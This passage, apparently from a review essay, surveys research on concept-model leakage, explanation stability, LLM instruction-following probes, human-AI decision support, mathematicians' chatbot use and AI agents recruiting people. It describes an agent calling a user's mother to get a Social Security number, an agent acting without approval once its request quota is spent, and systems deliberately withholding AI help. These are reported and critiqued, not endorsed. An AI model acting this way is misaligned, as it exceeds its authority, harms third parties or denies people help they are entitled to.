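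Across eight datasets, this score correlated at 0.49 to 0.84 with the accuracy that bottleneck models lost when the researchers corrected all their concepts. For an earlier impurity score by Espinosa Zarlenga and co-authors, the correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. Ordinary accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. Two models classified simple 3D shapes perfectly, but after full correction one kept its accuracy and the other fell 67 percentage points short of what the concepts allowed.

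Concept embedding models, though, can respond well to interventions and still have leakage. During training, a correction always selects the vector that matches the truth, so the network can learn to pack more information about the label into that vector than into the other. Setting p to 1 for the gull might then help because the "on" vector carries more information about the species, rather than because the wings are white. Parisini and colleagues found this effect on CUB and on one synthetic dataset, but not on three others. Their finding weakens the case made in 2022 and 2023 that people could understand and steer these models, since the response to corrections was a large part of the evidence.

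Parisini and colleagues also found that concept embedding models were more accurate when their vectors contained more label information, but that accuracy had no clear relation to how well the models predicted the concepts. There was an early sign of this in the 2022 experiments, where removing up to 90% of the CUB concepts left accuracy almost unchanged. They conclude that the design may be a poor fit for high-risk uses.

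Other researchers reached similar views. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, found in synthetic tests that the number of dimensions given to concepts strongly affects leakage. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that training a component to predict a concept doesn't stop it from encoding other things, and add a penalty for encoding anything unrelated to the concept.

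Espinosa Zarlenga has defended some leakage. *Learning to Receive Help* reported more leakage in its model than in earlier ones and suggested that it might be a healthy by-product of richer representations. When the concepts are incomplete, a model without leakage loses accuracy. His fuller reply, *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025), on which Weller is not an author, accepts that leakage does damage when an input is unlike the training data. In a badly blurred photograph, the gull's spare number could take a misleading value, and setting p to 1 would not correct it. The paper's new model, MixCEM, learns to use leaked information only when the input resembles its training data, and it gained accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. MixCEM answers the worry about reliability well, but it doesn't help the doctor in the biopsy example much, because on ordinary inputs the recommendation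 can still rest on information that no named concept shows.

### Heo's work on stable explanations and on instructions

Heo's papers with Weller continued to use feature importance and tried to make it more dependable. A tiny change to an image can rearrange the importance scores without changing the model's label. In *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (2023), Matthew Wicker, Heo, Luca Costabello and Weller calculated a limit on how much such a change can shift an explanation based on gradients, which measure how fast the output changes with each input.

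The method passes a range of inputs through the network at once. For example, a model might output 3 × (a − b) when a is larger than b, and zero otherwise. At a = 2 and b = 1, moving either input by up to 0.1 leaves a larger, so the importance of a is always 3. At a = 1 and b = 0.95, the same movement can make b larger, so the importance of a can be anything from 0 to 3. Training can also narrow such ranges. Of the methods the researchers compared, only this one produced networks with guaranteed stability on all six datasets. The guarantee covers only stability, so an explanation can still leave out something important.

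*Use Perturbations When Learning from Explanations* (2023), which Heo wrote with Vihari Piratla, Wicker and Weller, studies explanations that people give to a model. A person tells the model which parts of an input are irrelevant, such as the snow behind a wolf. Earlier methods pushed the importance scores of those parts towards zero, which required smoothing the model so heavily that its accuracy suffered. Heo and her co-authors instead trained the model to give the same answer however the irrelevant parts varied, and got better results. A person makes this kind of correction once, before the model is in use, whereas a concept intervention fixes a single case.

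Heo then worked on language models at Apple, without Weller. In *Do LLMs “know” internally when they follow instructions?* (2024), Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues tested whether a model's internal state shows in advance if it will follow an instruction. They trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, on the internal representations of prompts in four models. The probe found a direction that predicted whether the models would follow instructions on new tasks, but not for new types of instruction. Shifting the representations along this direction made the models follow instructions more often than random shifts did, without making the responses worse.

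The word "know" in the title overstates the finding, since the direction had more to do with how a prompt was phrased than with how hard the task or instruction was. Its failure on new types of instruction is also evidence against a single internal signal for following instructions, and Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) have since examined whether instruction-following is one process. A companion study, *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?* (Heo, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), found that existing methods of estimating uncertainty performed poorly when the model broke an instruction in a subtle way. Reading the model's internal states helped somewhat, but not enough in the more complex cases.

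## Studies of people and organisations that use AI

### Who reads the explanations

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from two groups for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020) to find out who was reading explanations of models. Other researchers were inventing new ways to explain models at the time.

The first group was about 20 data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not use explanation tools. Fiddler Labs, a company that sells such tools, led these interviews. The interviewers asked how the teams built models, where they ran into trouble and whether explanations would help. Most struggled to work out why a model did badly on certain inputs. Some wanted a warning when incoming data drifted from the training data, and others needed something to show customers or auditors.

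The second group was about 30 people from some 20 organisations, roughly half of them companies and half universities or other non-profits. The researchers asked whether and how these organisations explained their models' outputs, for whom and why. Feature importance was by far the most common method. The usual readers were the engineers who built the models, and they mostly used the explanations to look for faults before release. The paper describes eight uses in detail. Engineers read the explanations in five of them, and loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators in the other three. The paper does not list the person whose loan or insurance was at stake as a reader in any of the eight.

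One company had trained a network to detect when drivers raised their cheeks. Importance maps showed that the network was relying on the mouth, because people raise their cheeks when they smile, which is useful for an engineer to know. An insurer wanted to tell customers which past drivers had most influenced their premiums, but the calculation was too slow and kept picking out a few extreme drivers who resembled nobody else. Other organisations withheld explanations that their own experts disagreed with or that might reveal private training data.

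In 2017 Weller worried about companies soothing users with empty explanations. These interviews suggest that most users weren't getting any explanations at the time, but the sample can't show how common that was. Most organisations in the second group belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice and also employed three of the researchers, so they were probably more interested in transparency than the average company. The researchers didn't interview the people affected by the models, so the study provides little evidence of what those people would have wanted to know.

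Weller is the fourth of ten authors. Bhatt held a research fellowship from the Partnership on AI. He first presented the work at a 2019 workshop that Weller helped organise, according to the University of Cambridge.

### Learning when to offer help

Bhatt later ran experiments on when a person should see an AI system's answer. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced Modiste, a program that starts with no information about a person and learns which kind of help makes them most accurate.

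For each question, Modiste chooses what to show the person, such as a model's answer, other people's opinions, or nothing. The person answers, and Modiste records whether they were right. In the version that worked best, it chooses at random for the first 25 questions. After that, it looks up the eight most similar earlier questions and picks the option with the lowest error rate on them. Suppose the person answered four of those eight alone and got three wrong, and answered the other four with the model's help and got one wrong. The error rates are 0.75 and 0.25, so Modiste shows the model's answer.

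One time in ten, Modiste still chooses a form of help at random, because one that did badly at first through bad luck might otherwise never be tried again. The only trade-off in the method is between using the form of help that seems best and trying the alternatives. Modiste minimises expected errors, and does not account for the person's time or for skills they might lose by relying on a machine.

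The researchers tested Modiste on 80 people online. Thirty of them sorted pictures of animals, most of which had been deliberately degraded. Help came from a simulated model that was right only about deer and cats, or from other people's opinions, which were useful only for horses and frogs. By the end, people using the best version of Modiste made significantly fewer errors than people in any other condition, including those who always got the same help. But the researchers designed the task so that no single form of help would be enough, and there were only five people in each condition. The result shows that Modiste can learn a person's needs within 100 questions, but it doesn't show whether real jobs also require more than one form of help.

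The other 50 answered multiple-choice questions on biology, computer science, foreign policy and elementary mathematics, with help from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model. The model was right on 87% to 91% of the questions in the first three subjects. In mathematics, the researchers deliberately lowered its accuracy to 29%. People using Modiste did better than people working alone, but on average no better than people who always saw the model's answer. Modiste learned to hide the model's mathematics answers from some participants who were good at the subject.

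A current model would get nearly all of these questions right, so there would be little reason for Modiste to hide the model's answers. A more lasting finding is that Modiste worked less well for people who followed wrong advice or ignored good advice. One participant wrote of the AI, "sometime I trusted it too much".

Bhatt and Valerie Chen, of Carnegie Mellon University, contributed equally and tossed a coin to decide who would be listed first. Weller is sixth of seven authors, and Ameet Talwalkar, also of Carnegie Mellon, is last. The four had already written a paper together on using expert feedback to update models, which Bhatt's *Research* page dates to 2022.

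### Mathematicians and chatbots

Modiste requires immediate feedback on whether an answer was right. But someone working on a proof with an AI has a longer conversation, and may find a flawed reply useful. Collins, Jiang and colleagues (2023) built a website called CheckMate to study such conversations, and reported the results in *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions*, which the journal PNAS published in 2024.

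The participants were volunteers, from undergraduates to professors. Each chose one of six areas of undergraduate mathematics and tried to prove a different statement in it with the help of each of three models, InstructGPT, ChatGPT and GPT-4. They didn't know which model they were using. Afterwards they rated every reply from 0 to 6 for correctness and again for helpfulness. The study collected 25 entries and 261 interactions. The researchers stored no identifiers, so fewer than 25 people may have taken part.

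The ratings for correctness and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.83, but they sometimes differed. One GPT-4 reply scored only 2 for correctness, because it had several critical errors, but 4 for helpfulness, because it outlined a correct proof and included a theorem the participant needed. Other replies were entirely correct but so long-winded that they were only moderately helpful.

More worryingly, some participants who doubted they could solve a problem rated a wrong answer as completely correct. The same person rated both correctness and helpfulness, so mistakes like this probably make the two look more closely related than they are. Collins and her co-authors suggested having outside experts rate the conversations too.

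Three mathematicians also questioned GPT-4 at length. William Hart found that it often failed at school algebra rather than at the deeper mathematics. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, noticed that when he asked for an example with certain properties, GPT-4 tended to state one first and then justify it, even when the example was wrong.

AI systems no longer have these weaknesses. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI has since proved research results that had been open for decades. Software can check a proof written in a formal language, but it can't show whether a reader has understood one, or whether a student would notice an error in an informal answer. Recording and rating whole conversations is still a good way to study these questions, especially if the researchers also test what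 people have learned.

Collins and Albert Jiang led the work. Weller and Mateja Jamnik are its equal senior authors, and the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum is among the other authors.

### How people judge a game they have never played

Collins's work with Tenenbaum's group at MIT is more directly about human thinking. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how people judge a game from its rules alone. The paper appeared in Nature in 2026.

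The researchers wrote 121 two-player games, mostly variations on noughts and crosses. Players take turns to place pieces on a grid, but the size of the board and the length of the winning line vary, and some games have odd rules, such as one in which the first player to get three in a row loses. The researchers asked 238 people who had never played them how likely each game was to end in a draw, and how likely the first player was to win if it didn't.

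Their explanation is a computer model called the Intuitive Gamer. It works in two steps:

1. To choose a move, it looks only one move ahead. It scores each empty square by how much a piece there would help its own line and block the opponent's. It then picks a square at random, with better squares more likely.
2. To judge a game, it plays about six games against itself in this way and counts the results.

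Suppose the first player wins three of the six, loses one and draws two. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, the first player's average result is (3 − 1)/6, or about 0.33. The model therefore rates the game as favouring whoever goes first.

The researchers compared its judgements with people's, and did the same for players that think more or less:

| Simulated player | How it chooses moves | Variation in people's judgements explained |
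|---|---|---|
| Intuitive Gamer | Looks one move ahead | 81% |
| Expert Gamer | Looks about five moves ahead | 65% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | Searches many possible continuations | 60% |
| Random Gamer | Picks any empty square | 47% |

When the researchers split the participants in half, each half's average judgements explained 82% of the variation in the other's, so the Intuitive Gamer did about as well as the data allow. People's judgements were also reasonable. In the 78 games where the researchers could work out the result of perfect play, that result explained 62% of the variation in people's judgements.

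A second group of 246 people rated how much fun each game would be. The researchers used the simulated games to measure how balanced each game was, how long it lasted and how much thinking helped. These three measures explained 57% of the variation in the ratings, out of a possible 60%. This evidence is slightly weaker because the researchers fitted the weight of each measure to the ratings.

Another 302 people then played some of the games against each other. The Intuitive Gamer explained their moves better than the other two models in 37 of 41 games. It did worse in games where completing a line meant losing, and its advantage shrank late in a game, when fewer squares are left and people may look further ahead.

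This is strong evidence that beginners think ahead a little, but not far. It is weaker evidence that each person actually imagines about six games, since other processes could produce similar averages. The games are also of a familiar kind, and nobody yet knows whether the model would work for something like chess.

Weller is the sixth of nine authors. Six, including Tenenbaum, list an MIT affiliation, and Collins is one of five equal contributors. Zhang, Collins and colleagues (2024), including Weller and Tenenbaum, presented an earlier version, *People use fast, goal-directed simulation to reason about novel games*, at a cognitive science conference.

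Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) then put the same kinds of question to language models in *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*. Models trained to reason at length gave judgements closer to people's than ordinary language models did. But as models' judgements came closer to the results of perfect play, they matched people's less well. The models' ratings of fun were also more erratic. Weller is eighth of the 12 authors, and Tenenbaum and Princeton's Thomas Griffiths are the last two.

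### Thought partners

In *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (2024), Collins, Bhatt, Weller, Tenenbaum and nine co-authors argued for AI "thought partners", systems designed to reason with a person using a model of that person and of the world. The person and the system should be able to understand each other, and they should share enough knowledge of the world to work on the same problem. For example, a program teaching a new board game should know both the best move and the moves a beginner is likely to consider. The Intuitive Gamer is a small example of how to supply that knowledge of beginners.

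It is still unclear whether AI systems need a separate model of the user built in. Language models have become very capable without one, so more training may be enough. The games test is some evidence against this, since the models that judged games most accurately were not the ones that judged them most like people. But the test compared the models' own judgements with people's, and a model that gives the right answer itself might still predict a beginner's wrong one if asked.

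Collins marks Weller as one of four equal supervisors of the paper, with Tenenbaum, Griffiths and Vikash Mansinghka.

### When algorithms should resign

In *When Should Algorithms Resign?* (2024), Bhatt and the legal scholar Holli Sargeant proposed almost the opposite, that organisations should sometimes deliberately withhold AI help or attach a warning to it, and should build the rules for this into the system itself. They call this algorithmic resignation. Modiste is one way of doing it, because it hides a model's answer from people who do better without it. Bhatt lists only himself and Sargeant as authors, so Weller's link to the proposal is through Modiste.

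An employer could use such a system to keep useful tools from some staff. Modiste's creators warned that organisations might block access in a "big brother" sense, and thought that organisations might have to justify a refusal to the person concerned. They also suggested gentler versions, such as hiding the AI's answer until the person clicks to see it. This would leave people free to choose, though someone who trusts the AI too much could click every time.

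Better models also weaken the argument from accuracy, because fewer people will do better without them. The case for resignation then has to rest on other grounds, such as maintaining people's skills or making sure a person takes responsibility for the decision, neither of which Modiste measures.

### Why AI agents need people

Bhatt's recent public writing is about systems that act on their own, as was the 2023 paper on agentic systems that he signed with Collins and Weller. In *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World*, a sole-authored essay published in the magazine Noema on March 5, 2026, he argues that agents still depend on people to observe the physical world. An insurer's agent can open a claim, for instance, but somebody has to photograph the dented car. Software gets information from other software through an interface called an API, and Bhatt says agents are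 starting to treat people as a "Human API".

Each request may be small, but he thinks together they change who is in charge. A doctor who approves a treatment plan is using authority, while a doctor whom an agent sends to check for a fever is "functioning as a thermometer". The requests can also go to people who never agreed to them. In one of his examples, an agent needs its user's Social Security number while the user is in a meeting, so it calls the user's mother, having learned that she has the number and usually answers. This is also a problem for thought partners, since a system that models people well enough to help them can use that knowledge to get them to comply.

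Bhatt is also concerned that people may be blamed for an agent's decisions. If an agent ranks job applicants and a manager approves its first choice, the manager may face any discrimination claim. *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), by the research institute Data & Society, supports this part of the argument. It found that companies often rely on users to keep agents safe without giving users the authority or resources to supervise them, so users risk becoming "liability sponges".

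He proposes that agents log every request they make to a person, that their requests per hour be limited, and that people be able to find out what somebody else's agent has inferred about them. He argues that developers should stay responsible even when a user has clicked "yes". He doubts that algorithmic resignation would be enough here, because an agent that can hire people through an online marketplace can ask somebody else.

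Robots and wearable devices could make much of this unnecessary. Bhatt accepts that they may close parts of the gap but predicts, without giving evidence, that what agents need to know will grow faster than the hardware can follow. His point about blame is stronger, because a robot that photographs a car can't take legal responsibility for a claim.

A more serious problem with the hourly limit is that an agent that has used up its requests might go ahead without asking, even when it most needs a person's approval. Bhatt wants a limit because people who get too many requests stop reading them and approve everything, which is also dangerous. A limit on routine observations but not on approvals for risky actions would deal with both problems, though somebody would still have to decide which actions are risky.
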